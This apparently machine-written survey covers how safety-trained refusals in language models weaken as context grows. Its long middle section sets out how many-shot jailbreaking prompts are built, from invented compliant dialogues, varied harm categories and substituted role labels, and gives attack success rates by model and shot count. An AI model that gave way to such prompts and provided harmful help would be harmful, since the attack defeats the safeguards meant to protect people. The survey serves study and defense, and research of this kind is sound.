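# Erosion of safety-trained behavior in language models as context length grows

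## How safety training works and what a long context is

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to keep the values its developer intends. Most published training examples contain only a question or two and an answer, but people now give the same models whole books, code repositories or weeks of conversation. A model that refuses a request at the start of a conversation may answer the same request after 100,000 tokens of other text. Researchers want to know whether this happens and why, because the remedy depends on whether length alone weakens refusals or something in the long text does.

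### Tokens and the context window

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the preceding text, called the context, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The context includes the developer's instructions at the start (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, the output of tools such as web search, and the model's own reasoning so far. The context window is the largest context, in tokens, that a model accepts.

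In early 2023, a typical context window was about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words. A year later, Microsoft had trained *Phi-3* at 4,000 tokens and extended it to 128,000 by rescaling how the model represents positions in the text, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million, according to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024). The leading models of late 2026 accept about one million. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2, and AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models, or about 750,000 words. Users may get a smaller window than the model allows. For example, the Gemini app offers 32,000 tokens to people without a paid plan.

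A model may not work well throughout a large context window. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of models acting as agents with long inputs, found that Grok 4 Fast had lost much of its performance by 100,000 tokens, though its advertised window is two million.

### The stages of training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The sequences are short because long ones require much more computation. The attention layers relate each token to every token before it, so their computation grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence 16 times as long needs about 256 times as much. Meta began pretraining its largest Llama 3 model on sequences of 4,096 tokens and soon moved to 8,192, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

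The next stage is long-context extension, in which the developer continues pretraining on longer documents and usually adjusts how the model represents position. Meta extended Llama 3's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion tokens of text. It moved to the next step only once the model had regained its scores on short tasks and could reliably find a sentence planted anywhere in a text of the new length. The Allen Institute for AI extended its open model's window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens with far less text, 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on model size, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). About two thirds of that text was still short, because in a trial run a mixture with two thirds long text had lowered the model's scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mixture with one third long text.

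In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce the assistant's replies in example conversations. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization, a common method, each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a second model or an automatic check scores them. Safety examples can be included at any of these stages. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal, and others pair a harmless request that sounds alarming with a helpful answer, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

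Developers order the training stages differently. *Olmo 3* notes that GLM 4.5, a Chinese open model, went through long-context extension only after supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for domains such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate them all.

The order of training stages matters because a later stage can damage what an earlier one built. NVIDIA extended Nemotron 3.5 Super's context to one million tokens, then trained it on software data in sequences of 256,000 tokens. Its score at one million tokens on RULER, a benchmark of finding and counting things in long inputs, fell from 79.9 to 33.5. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised the score to 81.0, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The software stage also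 changed the data and roughly doubled the learning rate, so the shorter sequences may not be the only cause of the drop. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the Swiss open model Apertus, describes a similar risk from fine-tuning on short examples, which biases attention toward nearby text. Its team added a separate fine-tuning stage at 262,144 tokens. Both cases concern the ability to find information, and neither paper reports what happened to refusals.

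### How long the training examples are

The sequence lengths in training reports can be much longer than the conversations used for training. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra on sequences of 294,912 and later 515,000 tokens, but it packed many separate conversations into each one (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). A 200-token refusal in such a sequence is still a short example. The length of each conversation is the relevant measure here, and few developers publish it for safety data.

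*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of prompt length in safety training data. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues reused Olmo 3's public preference data to adapt models to Wolof, the main language of Senegal, and counted its tokens by category. The 26,706 safety pairs make up about a tenth of the data, and their prompts average 54 tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's context window. In two of the three safety collections, the average is below 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence. Even in the category meant to teach long-context skills, prompts average only 774 tokens.

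Long training examples exist for other purposes. *LongForge* (2026) compared nine sets of long-context instruction data, with average lengths from about 2,900 to 70,000 tokens.

| Training data | Average length in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning for helpfulness, all examples | 846 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3, long-context part of the same data | 38,136 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
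| Llama 3, preference data | 1,042 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Olmo 3, preference data, safety | prompt 54, preferred answer 612 | Lecorvé and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, preference data, long context | prompt 774, preferred answer 178 | Lecorvé and colleagues |
| Long-context instruction sets | 2,871 to 69,699 | *LongForge* |

In the part of Llama 3's fine-tuning data that Meta calls helpfulness data, long examples make up 0.11% of the examples but about 5% of the tokens. Meta gives no lengths for its safety data, though it describes adding examples in which the model stays safe after unsafe demonstrations. These are meant to defend against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. NVIDIA's fine-tuning of Nemotron 3 Ultra included about 135,000 safety examples, a third of them in English and the rest translations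 into six languages, but NVIDIA does not publish their lengths either. For Nemotron 3.5, it mostly reused the same collection and describes the additions by topic rather than length.

Length limits also tend to shrink toward the end of training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano model was given sequences of 512,000 tokens in continued pretraining and 256,000 in fine-tuning, but its long-context tasks in reinforcement learning were capped at 32,000. *WildTrace* (2026), which used Olmo 3's training data, set limits of 32,000 tokens in fine-tuning, 16,000 in preference training and 2,048 for a prompt in reinforcement learning. So the stages that most shape a model's conduct may also have the shortest inputs. All of this evidence comes from open models, and applying the same proportions to GPT, Claude or Gemini would be a guess.

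### Carrying a lesson over to new inputs

Using short examples for safety training would not be a problem if the learned behavior carried over to longer contexts, which is called length generalization. Language models sometimes do generalize this way. *Instella* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, reports that preference training on examples of at most 2,000 tokens improved results on long-context tasks. But the model had already been fine-tuned on long instructions, and the tasks tested general ability, so the result is weak evidence that refusals would carry over to long contexts.

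Compositional generalization means applying behavior learned on separate elements to combinations of them that training did not include. For example, a model might learn to refuse plainly harmful questions and, separately, to answer questions about long reports. A harmful question about a long report combines the two. A model could refuse every harmful one-line question and handle harmless text of any length, but still fail on the combination.

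Safety training may not carry over automatically to conditions it did not cover. Meta found that what Llama 3 had learned about safety in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and had to collect safety data for each one. A change in language is different from a change in length, but length may cause a similar problem. *When Refusals Fail* suggests, as one possible explanation for poor performance, that long tasks may fall outside the model's training data if that data consisted mainly of short sequences. Testing this would require access to the training data.

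### Four things that grow together

"Long context" covers several changes that usually happen at once:

- The number of tokens rises. This is length in the strict sense, and a single pasted book is enough to produce it.
- The number of turns rises, as user and assistant exchange more messages.
- The content changes. The added text may be meaningless filler, a manual on a dangerous subject, or a record of the assistant already giving way.
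- The distance grows between the request and the rules that should govern it, most obviously when the rules stand in a system prompt at the very beginning.

A conversation's length in tokens can vary independently of its number of turns. In Llama 3's fine-tuning data, the general English conversations average 6.3 turns and 974 tokens, while the long-context examples average 6.7 turns and 38,136 tokens, about 39 times as many. Experimenters can separate these and other factors by adding filler while keeping the number of turns fixed, replacing harmful examples with harmless ones of equal length, or repeating the rules just before the request. Position can also matter, even when the text stays the same. In *When Refusals Fail*, agents were substantially less accurate when the extra text came after the task description rather than before it.

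Only some of a model's rules are written in its context, where a request can be far from them. Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a refusal learned this way has no position in the text and no distance from a request. If repeating the system prompt restores a refusal, that suggests the model had trouble following written instructions, but it doesn't show that the safety training has weakened.

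Someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks adds tokens, turns and personal content while moving further from the opening instructions. In ordinary use, these four changes usually happen together. OpenAI's 2025 statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations could therefore refer to the effects of any one of them, or of several at once.

### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfills under a given attack. The two need not add up to 100%, because some responses neither refuse nor help. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives harmful help with 25 and produces irrelevant or garbled text for the other 15. Its refusal rate is 60% and its attack success rate is 25%. A grader who wrongly counts every response except a refusal as a successful attack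 would report an attack success rate of 40%.

Both rates record what the model did and miss changes that stop short of a different answer. Negative log-likelihood can detect these. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular response. For a context $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

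A lower value means a more likely response. If a longer context raises the probability of a particular harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the value falls from 13.8 to 6.9 with natural logarithms. A test that samples twenty answers would probably show no change. Outside safety, NVIDIA applied the measure to code sequences of more than a million tokens and found that later tokens were easier for Nemotron 3 Nano to predict, a sign that the model was using the earlier text. But the measure depends on which response the researcher chooses to score, and a model may become more likely to give that answer without becoming more likely to give harmful answers in general.

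Confusion caused by a long input can distort safety measurements in either direction. A model that has lost track of the input may fail to produce working harmful instructions, which lowers its attack success rate without making it safer. It may also fail to recognize a harmful request and begin to comply, which makes it look less safe although it is no more likely to help with requests it recognizes as harmful. Refusals are ambiguous too. In *When Refusals Fail*, some models refused much more often after a certain amount of padding, and the researchers suspected that something other than safety training caused the refusals.

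Giving the model harmless requests at the same context length is a useful check. If it also refuses those, or can no longer answer them correctly, a change in its response to harmful requests is weak evidence about its safety training. For this purpose, Meta reports a false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines) alongside a violation rate (how often a model's responses break Meta's safety policy). It measured both for Llama 3 on questions about long documents. It had no matching set of harmless requests for many-shot attacks, so it reported only the violation rate for those.

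## Experiments with many harmful examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking is the best-measured way a long context can override safety training. The attacker writes a fictional conversation in which an assistant complies with many harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. Researchers call each example exchange a shot. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to 256 shots on Claude 2.0 and ran some of the same tests on four other models, all since superseded. It remains the main study of how the effect grows with the number of examples and of why more safety training may not stop it. Anthropic briefed other AI developers on the attack before publication, according to its short summary of the work, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

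### How the 2024 study worked

The attack exploits in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Researchers had already tried a few harmful examples in short prompts, and the larger context windows of 2023 could fit hundreds.

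Anil and colleagues generated their examples with a model that followed instructions but had no safety training. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the model under attack, and sent this invented dialogue as a single message. ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented turns, so this form of the attack required access through a developer's programming interface (API).

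The study covered three kinds of unwanted behavior:

- Malicious requests. The team generated about 10,000 questions that broke AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.
- Malevolent personality. These were yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the examples gave the answers of someone with the trait.
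- Insults. The 568 questions were harmless, but the assistant in the examples insulted the user.

To count harmful answers, the team showed Claude 2.0 about a dozen labeled examples and had it classify each response as a refusal or potentially harmful. It was about 98% accurate on 2,000 human-labeled responses. The team also measured the negative log-likelihood of prepared harmful answers.

### Results on Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries

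Anil and colleagues describe the attack on Claude 2.0 as having no effect at five shots and working consistently at 256. The detailed figures for malicious requests run up to 205 shots:

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
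| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A safety test with eight examples per prompt would have found almost nothing. The researchers saw no plateau in the rate of harmful answers, even in the longest prompts, which contained nearly 70,000 tokens. This description fits three of the categories well, but the rate for discrimination rose by only three points between 128 and 205 examples, which may be leveling off or noise. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, so each was probably measured on 256 questions, with a margin of error of up to about six points.

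The number of examples needed depended heavily on the behavior. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. Rudeness is presumably easier to elicit than instructions for a crime, because nothing in the question itself would lead the model to refuse.

Only the personality test compared models from different developers. About 128 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the psychopathic answers almost every time. This shows that the weakness was not specific to one company's training. However, a yes-or-no questionnaire is an easy pattern to copy, and answering it badly does not give anyone dangerous help. Llama 2's context window was only 4,096 tokens, so the attack did not need a long context when the examples were short.

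A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier automated attack in HarmBench's published results had reached 2%. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaking techniques raised the figure to about 40%.

The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request concerned deception, examples only from the discrimination category failed to elicit harmful answers, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, though its success still rose with the number of examples. An attacker may therefore not need examples of the particular harm they want to elicit. Claude 2.0 seems to have learned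 a more general lesson from varied examples, such as that the assistant answers every request.

### The power law

In all three families of tests, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers fell along a regular curve as the number of shots grew. Anil and colleagues described it with a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

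The left side is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over many questions and their prepared harmful answers. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- $n$ is the number of shots.
- $C$ sets the starting height of the curve. If $K$ is zero, $C$ is the value at one shot.
- $a$, the exponent, sets how quickly each further doubling of the examples lowers the value. Doubling $n$ multiplies the first term by $2^{-a}$.
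- $K$ is the floor that the value approaches as the number of shots grows without limit.

When $K = 0$, taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log C - a \log n$, which is a straight line in $\log n$. The researchers therefore call $\log C$ the intercept and $a$ the slope, and plot both axes on logarithmic scales.

An invented example shows why the difference between $C$ and $a$ matters. Suppose that $K = 0$, $C = 100$ and $a = 0.5$, and that a model starts giving harmful answers once the value falls to 10. The number of shots required is

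$$n = \left(\frac{C}{10}\right)^{1/a} = 10^2 = 100.$$

If safety training doubles $C$ to 200, the attacker needs $20^2 = 400$ shots. If it instead leaves $C$ at 100 and halves $a$ to 0.25, the attacker needs $10^4 = 10{,}000$ shots. The longest prompts for Claude 2.0 used roughly 340 tokens per example. At that rate, 400 shots take up about 136,000 tokens and fit easily into the one-million-token context windows of 2026, but 10,000 shots exceed them at 3.4 million tokens.

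Results on harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve. As the team gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 more examples from six question-answering datasets, including trivia and commonsense reasoning, the correct answers became more likely according to a power law. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful material. If so, suppressing it may also damage the model's ability to learn from useful examples.

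### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured the curve repeatedly while Claude 2.0 went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept and left the exponent almost unchanged. The trained model started out less likely to give a harmful answer, but additional examples raised that likelihood at about the same rate as before. One figure caption describes the intercept as falling, but the text and plots show it rising.

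The team then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the training prompts contained between 1 and 10 shots. These covered every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and each prompt ended in a harmless response. In the reinforcement learning version, which used a smaller Claude 2.0 model, many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots replaced the usual safety prompts, and a second model penalized harmful answers. When the team tested the supervised models with up to 30 shots, the intercept had again risen and the exponent had barely changed. Reinforcement learning gave the same result, even when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the training mix.

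After enough supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely, since the model already gave such answers without them, but harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely.

A higher intercept can still help a developer. In the formula above, doubling $C$ multiplies the required number of shots by $2^{1/a}$, which is 4 when $a = 0.5$ but about 1,000 when $a = 0.1$. With a small exponent, a modest increase in the intercept can therefore make the attack too long for any existing context window. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited window, but they worry that context windows keep growing and that adding other jailbreaking techniques to the same prompt lowers the intercept again. A lasting remedy would have to bring the exponent close to zero or raise the floor $K$ above the level at which harmful answers appear.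 They saw no significant change in $K$ during training. In their tests, adding warnings before and after the prompt worked much better than adding examples of refusals, though this defense is separate from the model's training.

The experiment is a fairly narrow test of length generalization, because the training prompts had at most 10 shots and the test prompts at most 30. The paper gives no error bars, so "almost unchanged" is a judgment from the plotted curves. The researchers leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

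### Larger models learned faster

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on the insult test and needed fewer examples to reach a given likelihood of an insult. In the invented example, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number of examples needed from 100 to about 46. Anil and colleagues concluded that larger models might be more vulnerable because they are better at in-context learning, which would make the problem worse as models improve.

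The paper's appendix complicates the finding that larger models learn faster. On two harmless benchmarks, one of factual questions and one of math word problems, a single exponent fitted all sizes in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, and size changed only the floor of the curve. That formula failed on the psychopathy test, so neither pattern holds everywhere. The finding also comes from one developer's models with similar training, so it can't be used to predict how vulnerable a larger model with different safety training will be.

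### From log-likelihoods to harmful answers

The power law describes the probability of particular answers that another model had written in advance. A full answer contains many tokens, so its total probability is tiny. For malicious requests, the average negative log-likelihood was still in the hundreds at 64 shots, so Claude 2.0 would almost never have produced any of those answers word for word. Yet it gave some harmful answer to between 14% and 37% of such requests. These data show no threshold like the 10 in the invented example, and a developer cannot predict from the law alone how many shots it will take before a model begins to comply.

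A second difficulty is that the examples and the prepared answers came from the same source. As the examples accumulate, the model can learn their length, layout and tone as well as their compliance. All of these make the prepared answer more likely, but safety training isn't meant to stop the model from copying style. An unchanged exponent could therefore make the training look less effective than it was. The harmful answers in the table above show that the original Claude 2.0 learned more than style. For the models with targeted training, the paper relies on log-likelihoods, and Anthropic adds that harmful outputs "eventually appeared" with longer prompts but gives no rates.

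Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, used both measures on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found the same power-law relationship. Their other results show that the two measures can be only loosely connected. On one set of harmful questions, about 45% of the model's answers were inappropriate after 48 shots. The researchers then replaced the special markers for user and assistant turns with invented labels, as an attacker would have to do if the company running the model removed the real ones. The share of inappropriate answers fell to 1%, although the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token rose only from -0.11 to -0.06.

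They also obtained a different result from targeted training. About 4,000 training examples, including many-shot attacks followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer, flattened the slope on all four of their test sets. On three of them, further harmful examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. The judged answers improved too:

| Llama 3.1 8B after 48 shots | Inappropriate answers before training | Inappropriate answers after training |
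|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 44–46% | 2% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 0–3% |

The ranges come from two AI judges. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to including prompts with invented role labels in the training data. Without those prompts, the model did not generalize beyond its training set. Their study also differs from the 2024 study in that it tested no attacks longer than those used in training. The training prompts contained up to 49 harmful exchanges, or 65 in the case of insults, and the tests stopped at 48. The two studies are compatible if targeted training removes the effect of examples up to roughly the trained length and offers less protection beyond it.

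Neither study tested that directly. Ackerman and Panickssery extended the remaining slope on the first set of harmful questions and estimated that their trained model would start to fail at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, so a direct test should be possible.

Such extrapolations are risky because curves that fit the same measurements can give very different predictions at higher shot counts. Two more invented curves show this, one with $C = 100$, $a = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, and the other with $C = 98$, $a = 0.544$ and $K = 2$. Between 1 and 100 shots they differ by at most about 5%, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. At 10,000 shots, they give values of 1.0 and 2.7, which correspond to probabilities of 37% and 7% for a single answer.

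Anil and colleagues themselves found some evidence for another formula, which they call a bounded power law:

$$C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-a} + K$$

The constant $n_c$ is the number of shots at which the curve starts to bend toward a power law. Unlike the simple law, this one gives a finite value for zero shots. It also fitted the results better when there were few examples, though its extra parameter makes a good fit easier to obtain. A simplified mathematical model in the same paper predicts that the success rate approaches a fixed limit as examples accumulate, with the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to $1/n$. That limit need not be close to 100%. The regular curve is good evidence that more examples kept helping the attacker across the tested range, up to a few hundred shots, but only weak evidence that a sufficiently long prompt will always succeed.

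### Which later models resist

Several large models released after Claude 2.0 mostly resist plain many-shot prompts, while small open models remain vulnerable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, report these attack success rates for models without added defenses:

| Model | Shots | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 63.5% |
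| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% |

The rates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still rose with the number of shots, but they ended far below the 39% to 73% that Claude 2.0 reached with 205 shots. The tests used different questions and judges, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B was most vulnerable at 64 shots and somewhat less so in longer prompts, so more shots did not always make a model more vulnerable. The paper's shot counts are also inconsistent. Its main comparison lists 39.5% for Qwen2.5 at 32 shots, but its test of different lengths lists the same figure at 256 shots. The shot counts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the main comparison and may be wrong too.

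Resistance to this attack does not imply resistance to others. In the same study, GPT-4o complied with 46% and 89% of HarmBench requests under two attacks that build up over several turns. The Llama results also need careful interpretation because *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that repeated harmless examples could also jailbreak Llama models, so the harmful content may not have been needed. This question is discussed with the filler-text experiments.

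OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also resisted many-shot attacks well. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks succeeded against o1-preview and o1-mini on fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Rewording the requests in the past tense raised the rate to as much as 25%. OpenAI had not trained these models to resist many-shot attacks.

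To test whether reasoning was the cause, the team used arithmetic and math problems, where success is easy to define. They told the model to ignore a marked section of the prompt, then filled that section with examples of wrong answers, such as the correct answer plus one. More examples made the model more likely to copy the error, but for any number of examples, the error rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases a little reasoning first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some computation to work out the pattern in the examples.

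More reasoning brought no clear benefit on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to how often it was debatable whether an answer broke OpenAI's policy. The arithmetic results show that a model can learn to disregard a pattern in its context if it has a clear rule and time to apply it, but they do not explain why the rate on harmful requests was low to begin with.

Newer models still tend to follow harmful examples. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 up to 12 harmful examples, slightly altered to make them more effective. With text examples, the success rate rose from 10.8% with no examples to 46.9% with 12 on GPT-5.4, and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5. Variety again increased the success rate, which rose on GPT-5.4 from 26.2% to 41.9% when the same number of examples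 came from eight categories of harm instead of one. The researchers explain these results with a Bayesian model in which each example counts as evidence about how the assistant behaves.

Stronger alterations also raised the success rate, so these figures do not show how the two models would respond to plain examples. They also do not cover long contexts, because a dozen examples is a small fraction of what the models accept. The researchers also spread the examples over several turns for a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. With eight text examples, the success rate was 47% over several turns and 53% in a single prompt, so the number of examples seems to have mattered more than the number of turns.

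A company can also block a many-shot prompt before the model reads it. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), 256-shot prompts had a 0% success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but safety filters in OpenAI's API had stopped them from reaching the model. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's own training would have withstood them.

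## Theories of how examples in the context override training

The power law describes how quickly harmful examples take effect but does not explain why they work. Most explanations treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. In these explanations, safety training gives a very low starting probability to text in which an assistant helps with harmful requests, and enough examples of such help can outweigh it. Researchers disagree about how fast the evidence adds up and whether safety training changes anything besides the starting probability.

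### Inferring the kind of text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that in-context learning is a by-product of pretraining. A document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing to predict the text well. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", is not a real biography, but it is similar enough that GPT-3 makes "Polish" the most likely next word.

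Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

This is Bayesian inference. Each concept starts with a prior probability, and the prompt raises or lowers it according to how well the concept predicts the text so far. The model does not need to do this calculation explicitly, as long as its predictions match those the calculation would give.

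Prompts made of separate examples contain jumps, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that would be rare in a real document. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet because they give more information.

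The idea was tested on small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, or when the examples followed a concept absent from that text. If the same is true of large models, harmful examples can only bring out behavior that a model learned in pretraining. That would still include much harmful behavior, because text from the internet contains plenty of it.

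### A mixture of good and bad behavior

The theory of Xie and colleagues covers pretrained models only. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to models with safety training. They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component:

$$P = w\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}$$

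The weight $w$ is the bad component's share before the model has read anything. In this theory, safety training reduces $w$, but not to zero. When a prompt contains text that the bad component is more likely to produce than the good one, the bad component's weight increases, and the model's next sentence is more likely to come from that component.

The main theorem of the paper gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to restore the bad behavior:

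$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average evidence that each sentence from the bad component supplies. Wolf and colleagues score behavior from -1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's expected score never exceeds some negative ceiling. After a prompt of this length, the whole model's expected score is at most $\varepsilon$ above that ceiling. The weight $w$ appears only inside a logarithm, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the required prompt by a fixed number of sentences.

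The paper also covers three common safeguards, and in each case the attack still works but takes more text:

- A system prompt that asks for good behavior counts as evidence for the good component. The attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to its length.
- In a conversation, the model's own refusals count the same way, so an attack spread over several turns needs more text than one in a single prompt. By the same reasoning, a harmful reply would help the attacker with the next request.
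- If the developer samples many answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of samples.

### How many examples it takes

The core of the theorem follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by how much more likely the prompt is under one component than under the other. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition. If each of $n$ examples supplies the same evidence $\beta$, then

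$$\log \text{posterior odds} = \log \text{prior odds} + \beta n.$$

The two components are in balance when the left side is zero, so the number of examples required is

$$n = \frac{-\log \text{prior odds}}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the odds against the bad component start at a million to one, so its log prior odds are -13.8. Suppose also that each example supplies 0.5 nats of evidence (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit), which multiplies the component's odds by about 1.65. Reaching even odds then takes 13.8 / 0.5 = 27.6, or 28 examples. If the odds start at a billion to one, the log prior odds are -20.7 and reaching even odds takes 42 examples. The attacker therefore needs only 14 more examples when safety training makes the prior odds a thousand times lower.

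The probability of the bad component rises suddenly. If the odds against it start at a million to one, its probability is 0.015% after 10 examples, 2.2% after 20, 55% after 28 and 98.5% after 36.

Constant evidence per example is probably too generous to the attacker, because the measured power law suggests that later examples add less than earlier ones. If the total evidence grows with the square root of $n$ instead, balance requires $0.5\sqrt{n}$ to equal 13.8 or 20.7, and the numbers are much larger:

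| Prior odds against the bad component | Examples needed if evidence is $0.5n$ | Examples needed if evidence is $0.5\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A million to one | 28 | 764 |
| A billion to one | 42 | 1,718 |

The longest prompts for Claude 2.0 used 340 tokens per example. At that length, 764 examples take up about 260,000 tokens and 1,718 take up about 584,000. Both totals fit into the largest context windows of 2026 but exceed those of 2023.

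Text that is equally likely under both components does not change the odds between them. In this theory, a long context matters only because it can hold more evidence, so pasting in a novel should not change how often the model refuses.

### Where real models may break the assumptions

Wolf and colleagues summarize their result as applying to any behavior that a model has some probability of showing, which is too broad without their other assumptions. The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a good and a bad component, and it requires that the bad one be recognizably different from the good one and keep a fixed share of the mixture however long the text becomes. For example, a model that picks every word at random, regardless of the prompt, gives every harmful text some tiny probability, but no prompt can make that text more likely.

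The theorem also assumes that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt. Safety training might break this assumption, for example by teaching a model to refuse after a long run of harmful answers. The targeted training by Ackerman and Panickssery may have worked this way, since it flattened the effect of further examples instead of only lowering the initial odds of a harmful answer. The theorem's conclusion could still hold for prompts longer than those they tested.

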